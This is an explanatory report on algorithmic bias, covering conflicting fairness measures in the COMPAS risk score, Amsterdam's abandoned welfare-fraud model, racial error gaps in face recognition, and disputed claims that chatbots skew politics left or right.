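# Algorithmic bias in AI systems, and whether it skews society along racial or ideological lines

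## What does it mean to call an AI system biased, and what does the larger claim say?

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's systematic tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others or to favour one side of a contested question. The term covers very different systems. Courts use software to score defendants, police use it to match faces, employers use it to sort applications, and hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots questions, some of them about politics. Some people use research on these systems to make a larger, more political claim, that the biases add up and push whole societies along racial or ideological lines. They disagree about the direction of the push.

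### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a system that sorts people or things into categories, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated the first stage of hiring. Their software turned each résumé and job description into a long list of numbers representing its content, then scored each résumé by how closely its list matched the job description's. The top 10% of résumés for each job went through, so the threshold depended on who else had applied. Other systems fix the threshold in advance, for example at a credit score of 650.

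In many classifiers, the scoring rule comes from past cases. A bank's developers, for example, feed in records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid, and the software finds a formula that would have predicted those outcomes. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, her report as a United Nations Special Rapporteur, Ashwini K.P. (2024) points out that designers still pick the variables, set the thresholds and decide what counts as success. Any of these choices can tilt the result even when the data represent everyone perfectly.

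ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on language models, which are systems trained on text to produce text. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In the second stage, post-training, people or other software rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Post-training shapes a chatbot's manners, what it refuses to do and how it responds when asked for an opinion. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech’s Centralization of Power* calls this stage "alignment" and describes it as the likely point at which engineers at Meta and xAI can steer political output. Companies also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model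 receives before the user's first message, and they can change it without further training. Bias can enter through the training text, the ratings or the system prompt, whether or not anyone intends it.

The two kinds of system overlap, since an employer can use a language model as a classifier to rate applicants. Wilson and Caliskan's scores also came from language models.

### Four meanings of "bias"

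One form of bias is a difference in error rates between groups. A classifier that predicts loan defaults can err by flagging someone who would have repaid or by passing someone who will default. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who do not have the predicted outcome, here the people who would have repaid. If that rate is higher in one racial group, people in that group who would have repaid are wrongly flagged more often.

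*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. The usual test is to change the trait and nothing else. Wilson and Caliskan took real résumés and put names on them that Americans associate with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. If a résumé's score changes when only the name has changed, the name caused the difference. Deleting names does not guarantee equal treatment, because a model can pick up hints of race from an address or even a choice of words.

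A rule has a *disparate impact* when it never mentions race but has markedly worse results for one group. Ashwini K.P. gives the example of a lender that uses credit scores as a proxy for risk. If some groups tend to have lower scores, partly because of past exclusion, they will get fewer loans even though the rule looks the same for everybody.

A *slanted* answer favours one political side in what it asserts, leaves out or emphasises, even if nothing it says is false. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answered a question about the death penalty by recommending abolition, on the ground that human life is always valuable. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder, and American readers saw it as left-leaning.

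A system can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 would. The lender's score ranks everyone correctly, and a single cut-off approves exactly the people who would repay. The lender doesn't consider anyone's group and makes no errors, so there is no disparate treatment and no gap in error rates. But it approves 80% of A and 50% of B, which is a large disparate impact.

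Now suppose the lender closes that gap by approving the top 65 people in each group, which removes the disparate impact. But 15 of the 80 reliable people in group A are now refused a loan, a false positive rate of about 19%, while the rate in group B is zero. The lender also had to set a different cut-off for each group, which is disparate treatment. Each rule is fair by one definition and biased by another. The long dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, grew out of a conflict of this kind.

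Slant is a separate matter. A loan classifier produces no political statements, and a chatbot can give one-sided answers about the death penalty without ranking people. Slant is also harder to measure, because people can count approvals and errors once someone has chosen a definition, but they disagree about the midpoint from which to measure slant. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford whose work Harrison describes, concedes that users may see a factually incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted.

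### The larger claim as a chain

It is one thing to find bias in a system and another to conclude that AI is skewing society. To get from the first to the second, all of the following have to be true:

1. The biases exist in systems that people actually use, and not only in laboratory versions.
2. They run in a consistent direction.
3. They reach many people.
4. They change what people decide or believe.
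5. The changes accumulate instead of cancelling out.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If two hiring tools were both badly biased, one against Black applicants and the other against white applicants, employers who used them would still wrong individuals, but without skewing the country toward either group. A chatbot might lean left in every answer without changing its users' views, and a recruiter may overrule biased software.

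Reach is perhaps the easiest part of the larger claim to accept. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* puts ChatGPT alone at roughly 900 million weekly users, and argues that if people replace a wide range of sources with a few models' answers, information flow becomes more centralised whatever they ask about. But only some of those users ask about topics like abortion or immigration, so the relevant reach is smaller.

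It is harder to show that bias accumulates. The best argument that it does is the feedback loop Ashwini K.P. describes, in which a biased system's decisions produce new records that feed into the next round of decisions. If software sends more police to one district, the police make more arrests there, and the arrest figures then seem to justify sending more. The arguments against accumulation are that people have other sources of information, rival products compete, and a change of opinion can reverse within days.

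Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five links in the chain, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold (0.8⁵). The links are probably not independent, since a bias with a consistent direction is also more likely to accumulate, so the figure would be somewhat higher, but still well short of 80%.

### Three versions of the claim

**AI harms minorities.** Ashwini K.P. states this version most fully. She starts from systemic racism, by which she means a web of laws, practices and attitudes that produces discrimination whether or not anyone intends it, and in which unfairness in one area of life feeds unfairness in others. She argues that AI learns from records of that world and then makes decisions in policing, education and health care at once, so the separate harms feed one another and deepen a racial and ethnic oppression that already runs through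 the whole of society. On her account, the harm compounds because the usual ways of catching it do not work. A court can often find evidence of why a human official treated someone badly, but an automated decision may leave no such trail, and the public tends to think of technology as neutral.

The argument's strength is that biases can accumulate, so no single bias has to be large. But it relies heavily on the premise that the various systems err in the same direction, which has to be checked for each system.

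**AI favours minorities and the left.** Vice President JD Vance made the political half of this case in a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026. According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he argued that the creators of nearly all powerful models, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, are very secular and very progressive, and that without accountability "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat". If he is right about the developers, their shared views would largely explain why the alleged bias runs in one direction. Users who switched to a rival chatbot would meet the same outlook, unlike readers who can switch to a different newspaper, and would have trouble noticing what either chatbot had filtered out.

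The official statement of this view is President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include discrimination by race or sex, the manipulation of racial representation in a model's output, and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. This definition mixes several senses of bias. Ashwini K.P. bases her case on systemic racism, so the two camps disagree about what counts as bias as well as about the facts. She would see adjusting a model to offset systemic racism as correcting a bias, while under the order it would count as introducing one.

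Jason Hausenloy, an AI policy researcher, makes the racial part of the claim in Legal Insurrection's *New Research*. He argues that language models favour Black over white and female over male candidates in hiring, and that this matters because recruitment platforms process hundreds of millions of profiles. Unlike Vance, he thinks it unlikely that the companies are doing this on purpose; in his view they do not understand their own models well enough. His argument therefore does not depend on developers having meant to favour anyone.

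People who hold the first version reject all this. In a story carried by MarketBeat, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, responded to the order by saying "there's no such thing as woke AI".

**Owners steer AI to the right.** This worry is more about control than training data. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, focuses on Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, and its role on the social network X. He concedes that Grok has fewer users than ChatGPT. But anyone on X can ask it to rule on what is true during a public argument, and its reply then circulates like any other post and can become training data for later versions. Musk has also announced that Grok will choose which posts people see. One owner would then control the chatbot that people ask to settle arguments, the selection of posts they see, and some of the data used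 to train later versions. Musk describes Grok's purpose as maximal truth-seeking.

Others who make the larger claim extend it beyond the blatant cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Elon Musk’s terrifying vision for AI*, is more troubled by subtle slant that people absorb without noticing. beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots* reprints part of an article in The Atlantic in which he and Damon Beres warn that whoever controls a chatbot can now influence which facts reach the public. Senator Edward Markey (2025), a Democrat, wrote to the heads of five large AI companies on the day Trump signed the order. He called the belief in "woke" chatbots baseless and argued that firms with federal contracts worth millions or billions would have a financial reason to avoid output that upsets the administration. That incentive could spread a rightward tilt to companies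 whose owners don't want one. Markey's evidence that xAI had already tried to create such a tilt is thin, because he quotes a post in which Grok described its training that way, and chatbots' accounts of how they were built are unreliable.

The last two versions conflict over Musk. Vance exempts him from the charge of pushing politics through AI, while Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that he is the only owner who has been caught doing it. Schaul (2026) describes the same dispute between the parties in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, then turns to a test of the chatbots.

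The three versions are more compatible than their holders suppose. An old risk score could disadvantage Black defendants in the same city where a new language model favours Black job applicants. Most chatbots could lean left this year, and an owner could shift one of them to the right next year. But AI's overall effect on society cannot go in opposite directions on the same question at the same time.

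### How large is an effect?

Measuring influence requires a unit, such as the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10 percent of its starting level. If a tool invites 10% of one group to interview and 12% of another, the gap is 2 points, or 20 percent of the lower rate. Both descriptions are correct, but 20 percent sounds much worse.

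Studies of attitudes often ask people to place themselves on a scale, and one study's scale may run from 1 to 7 and another's from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are:

effect in SDs = (average answer of people who saw the AI output − average answer of people who did not) ÷ SD

If answers on a 0-to-100 scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 25, about two thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. An effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 69th. For a yes-or-no question, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who answer yes. When opinion is evenly split, the SD is 0.5, so a shift of 4 percentage points is 0.08 SD.

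Neither unit measures how long a shift lasts. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million voters changes how 100,000 people vote only if it lasts until polling day.

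## Why can the same risk score be called both fair and biased?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software combines their answers with their criminal records into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. US judges have used such scores to decide on bail and sometimes on sentences.

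The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica began the dispute over the program in 2016. Its *Machine Bias* notes that race is not among the 137 questions and that the developer, Northpointe, keeps its exact calculations secret. Northpointe later became equivant, and its *Official Response to Science Advances*, issued under that name, adds that most of these questions record a defendant's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

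### What each side measured

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, kept those from before trial, and matched them with court records. Anyone with a new arrest within two years counted as a reoffender, leaving aside traffic tickets and some other minor matters. The main comparison covers 7,214 defendants and treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts for Black and white defendants:

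| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared COMPAS's error rates by race. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. It wrongly gave low scores to 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

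Northpointe looked at how often flagged defendants reoffended, which is what a judge looking at one wants to know. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. The company called that fair because a flag meant roughly the same thing in both groups. Among defendants with low scores, the figures were 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants. By Northpointe's measure, then, COMPAS was if anything a little lenient towards Black defendants, which does not help ProPublica's case.

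*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes, as most accounts now do, that both sides were right about what they measured. Later work on the same records has changed some details. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changes ProPublica's headline figures, because a false positive rate counts only people without a new arrest. It does affect Northpointe's figures, because with fewer reoffenders in the data, a flag was right less often than either side thought.

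Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) asked in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* whether Black and white defendants in the same risk category were rearrested at the same pace. They detected no difference in the first months. Among low-risk defendants, a gap became statistically significant after about nine months, and it remained when they compared people with identical scores. So whether COMPAS passes a test like Northpointe's depends partly on how long researchers follow the defendants. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and social support could produce the gap over time. The debate has mostly been about Black and white defendants, but *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) applies a range of accuracy and fairness tests to Hispanic defendants in the same data.

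### The definitions in symbols

G is a person's group, S is their risk score, Ŷ = 1 means the system flags them, and Y = 1 means the predicted outcome happens. P(X | Z) is the share of people with Z who also have X.

*Demographic parity* requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

COMPAS clearly fails demographic parity, since it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones. The four-fifths rule in US hiring is a loose version of the same standard. Few people defend demographic parity for risk scores, because it ignores whether defendants reoffend.

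*Equal error rates* is ProPublica's standard. It requires both kinds of mistake to be equally common in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The top line compares false positive rates (FPR), and the bottom line compares false negative rates (FNR), the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses.

*Calibration* requires a given score to mean the same observed chance of the outcome in every group. For every score s:

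P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Northpointe used *predictive parity*, a measure related to calibration but coarser, because it considers only whether a person's score is above or below the cut-off. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, to be equal across groups. A calibrated score can fail this test. If most flagged people in one group score 9 or 10 and most in the other score 5 or 6, flags will be correct more often in the higher-scoring group, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and also came close to predictive parity.

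### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica found was a consequence of the property Northpointe was defending. Take a group of N people with base rate p, meaning that a share p of them reoffend. There are pN reoffenders, and the system catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correct flags is pN(1 − FNR). If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

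FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group, because it only rearranges the definitions. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
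| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged (correct flags ÷ 0.75) | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Group A has more wrong flags because it has more flags altogether, and it has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

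The designer can lower A's false positive rate to 8.6%, but then the PPV, the FNR or both must change. Keeping the PPV at 75% would mean missing 74% of A's reoffenders instead of 40%. Keeping the FNR at 40% would raise A's PPV to 87.5%, so a flag would mean a higher risk in A than in B, and a judge would have reason to treat flagged people differently by group. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to match the white false positive rate at equal PPV. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group.

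The equation also gives an estimate of how much of the Broward gap comes from base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white defendants, the Black false positive rate would have been about 38%. The actual false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Split this way, roughly two thirds of the gap comes from the difference in base rates.

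Chouldechova's result concerns a score with a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about the scores themselves, treated as probabilities. The theorem involves three conditions. The first is a strict form of calibration, in which, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

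Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y), or x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is when every score is correct, as it was for the lender in the previous section whose score ranked every applicant correctly. Then y = 1 and x = 0, and the division is impossible.

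Neither exception helps a court much, because nobody can predict crime perfectly and base rates are rarely equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can nearly satisfy all the conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their proof applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges estimating risks by hand would face the same limit.

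### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

The theorems don't rule out that one of the conflicting measures is a bad one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a bad measure of fairness. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%. In group A, 50 people have a risk of 50% and 50 have a risk of 10%. In group B, 20 people have the higher risk and 80 the lower. The court detains only the higher-risk people in each group, and half of them would not have reoffended, which is 25 people in A and 10 in B. The false positive rate is therefore 25 out of the 70 people in A who would not have reoffended (36%) and 10 out of 82 in B (12%). The rates differ even though the court treated everyone at the same risk the same way, regardless of group.

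Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Decisions about people close to the cut-off show whether a court holds two groups to the same standard. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within each group. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence, so the distributions differed.

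Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that forcing error rates to match can hurt both groups. If 25% is the right cut-off, equalising false positive rates in Broward would require cut-offs of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, but its reasoning only works in this order.) The court would then jail white defendants at risks it considers acceptable in other people. Since victims of violence usually know their attackers, much of the extra crime from releasing high-risk Black defendants would fall on Black neighbourhoods.

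Equal false positive rates can also come from worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants until the false positive rates matched. The score then ranked a randomly chosen Black reoffender as riskier than a randomly chosen Black non-reoffender only 57% of the time, compared with 76% before the blurring and 50% for a coin toss. In a later version of the paper under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that formal fairness rules typically lead to policies that an alternative could improve on for every goal the decision-maker cares about.

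The objection shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove discrimination. But it doesn't clear COMPAS of bias, because it assumes that the score tracks real risk reasonably well. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data, an inaccurate classifier cannot fully apply one standard of true risk to everyone. COMPAS was not very accurate. ProPublica found that it ranked a pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

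The distribution of estimated risk also depends on which data the designer uses. Jabri (2019) found in *Predictive Power at What Cost?* that adding data on defendants' neighbourhoods hardly improved prediction in Broward County but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates.

Calibration has a similar weakness, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves point out. A bank that wants to refuse Black applicants could score people by postal district alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each district default equally often, the scores are calibrated, because people with the same score default equally often whatever their race. But if Black applicants mostly live in districts with high default rates, the bank can still turn away nearly all of them, including many who would have repaid. A developer that reports only calibration has therefore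 not shown that its system is fair.

### Arrests are not crimes

All these figures measure new crimes by new arrests. Police don't solve most offences. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that they cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded base rates will be wrong.

Suppose 400 people out of 1,000 reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 24% and 16%. A score that accurately predicts arrests will rate the more heavily policed group as one and a half times as risky, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The score would still pass Northpointe's test. A health-care algorithm had the same kind of flaw because it used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for illness.

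In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) report that race has a causal effect on COMPAS scores, and that the kind of regression model they take COMPAS to be amplifies racial bias already in the data. They also dispute the claim that making a score fairer reduces public safety. Researchers usually measure that reduction as a loss of accuracy in predicting new arrests. But if arrests are a skewed record of crime, a score that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime just as well or better.

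That is a good argument against treating lost accuracy as lost safety, but it is weaker as evidence about base rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai see no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but they also note that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. Without reliable data on who commits crimes, nobody can show that the rates are equal, either. Arrest data are presumably most skewed for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession, and less skewed for violent crimes that victims report. Corbett-Davies and Goel used arrests for violent offences and still found a large racial gap, though they call those figures approximations and say that past discrimination helped to produce real differences in reoffending.

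Skewed records also weaken ProPublica's case. A flagged defendant who reoffends without getting caught counts as a false positive, so uneven policing distorts error rates as well as calibration. Uneven enforcement can even make the error rates look better. In a hypothetical from Corbett-Davies and Goel, prosecutors begin charging many Black people with minor drug offences. These defendants have a low risk of violence and are released before trial, which adds to the number of people correctly left unflagged. The Black false positive rate falls, even though the policy has hurt Black people.

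### Which mistakes matter more?

Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and how a risk score is used affects which group it disadvantages. She shows that if a flag lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve more time on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The difference is the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, or about two and a half months with the Broward figures if a flag adds a year. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, as US federal probation officers do. If a flag brings drug treatment or job training, the same gap means that more Black people get help they did not strictly need, and the 48% of white reoffenders whom the score missed have the stronger complaint.

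Philosophers have tried to make such choices less arbitrary. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* traces the measures to the egalitarian principles behind them and considers which contexts each principle suits. Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that the measures can conflict, decline to recommend how to choose between them.

The dispute is about facts as well as values, including how much policing skews arrest records and whether neighbourhood data improve a prediction. Two people who agree about the harm of a wrongful detention could still disagree about COMPAS because they believe different things about the police.

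### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam had good reasons to be careful about these choices. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of child-benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm. Since 2019, the city's welfare department had been developing Smart Check, a classifier to select welfare applications for investigation. The department wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Investigations can involve demands for bank statements and unannounced home visits, and more than half found nothing wrong.

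The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built its model. Developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which could have stood in for ethnicity. The city also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

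Then it tested for bias, and found plenty. The journalism nonprofit Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results and published them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. These are the figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
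| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The pattern is very close to the one in COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but its flags on them were also more often correct. The city had to choose a measure, and it chose the share of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of those with Western ones.

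To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had made serious errors, and more weight to cases in which such an applicant had done nothing wrong. They did the reverse for Western nationalities. This almost closed the gap in the city's chosen measure. But, as the formulas predict, it widened the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were correct. The model also unintentionally became less fair to full-time parents. Internal tests suggested that it picked out the right applications better than caseworkers did, so the city went ahead.

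In the 2023 live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also failed at its main purpose, as investigations went up and the share that found a real problem barely changed.

More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a cut-off that suited the training data flagged far too many real applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced that number. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The correction had worked on one set of applications but not on the next, which is a risk for any system that developers adjust until a test shows no bias.

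In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he could hardly have justified a system with such a large bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another year to improve the system, but he conceded that the city could not rule out that it discriminated. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

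Some critics would have stopped the system even if its results had been equal across groups. An advisory council that included benefit recipients told the city in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everybody was disproportionate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the discrimination researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud than to optimise the software that looks for it.

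Applications went back to the caseworkers. While developing the model, the city had also tested the caseworkers' decisions and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city did not correct for these biases, and by 2025 it had several times postponed the report it had promised on them.

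## Do systems that identify, treat and police people make more errors for some races?

The disputes over COMPAS and Smart Check were mostly about how to count errors. The source of an error also matters, because it largely determines whether anyone can fix it. Developers trained face recognition software on too few kinds of faces. A US health-care program predicted medical spending, although hospitals wanted to know how ill patients were. Crime-forecasting software relies on police records, which depend partly on where officers have already been.

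### Face recognition and its training photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of face photographs and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from the parliaments of three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points.

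*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex. People often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which is the separate task of working out who someone is. Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for any two faces. If the score reaches a *match threshold*, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more misses. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, because the system cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

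The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published the first large study of face recognition errors by race in 2019. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases. When the software compared photographs of two different people, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

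The industry replied that these are large multiples of tiny numbers. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, against 0.01% for white men. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, where the software makes a single comparison. It is much weaker for a *one-to-many search*, in which the software compares one face with everybody in a database. If the false match rate is f and the database holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is

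1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly N × f when the result is small.

At the rates in the association's example, a search of just 500 photographs of people of the same race and sex would produce a false match for 39% of Black women and 5% of white men. A sensible operator would raise the threshold for such a search. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats with a false match rate of one in a million. Even then, the system would flag about five innocent people a day if 10,000 people visited. (The formula doesn't fit every product, since some algorithms keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows.)

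The consequences of a mistake differ too. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again. A police search that misses a suspect does not harm that person and may help them, but a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

### How large is the gap now?

NIST's figures from December 2025 come from a database of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe, and use region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. NIST measured how often a search for somebody who wasn't in the database returned a match. In one of its examples, this happened about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to return a false match, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference. In another example, no group's rate was more than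 three times that of East European women.

NIST also estimated false match rates after allowing for the size of each group in the database. In its examples, the rate for West African women was then about 4 to 60 times the rate for East European women. So some developers have reduced the gap a great deal since 2019, and others still sell or submit software with a very large one. Miss rates differ much less between groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes 2022 results in which the worst-off group's miss rate was almost always less than twice the average across groups, while its false match rate was from 6 to more than 300 times the average.

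Bad photographs cause some of the misses, because poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face. But false matches occur even with clear portraits, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in the training photographs as one possible cause. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) supports this with evidence that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Training data are probably not the only cause, though, since false matches are also generally more common among women and old people.

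### What British police found in their own system

British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and ran them through the same software with a database of about 180,000 photographs. The false match columns give the share of searches that returned someone when the volunteer was not in the database:

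| Match threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
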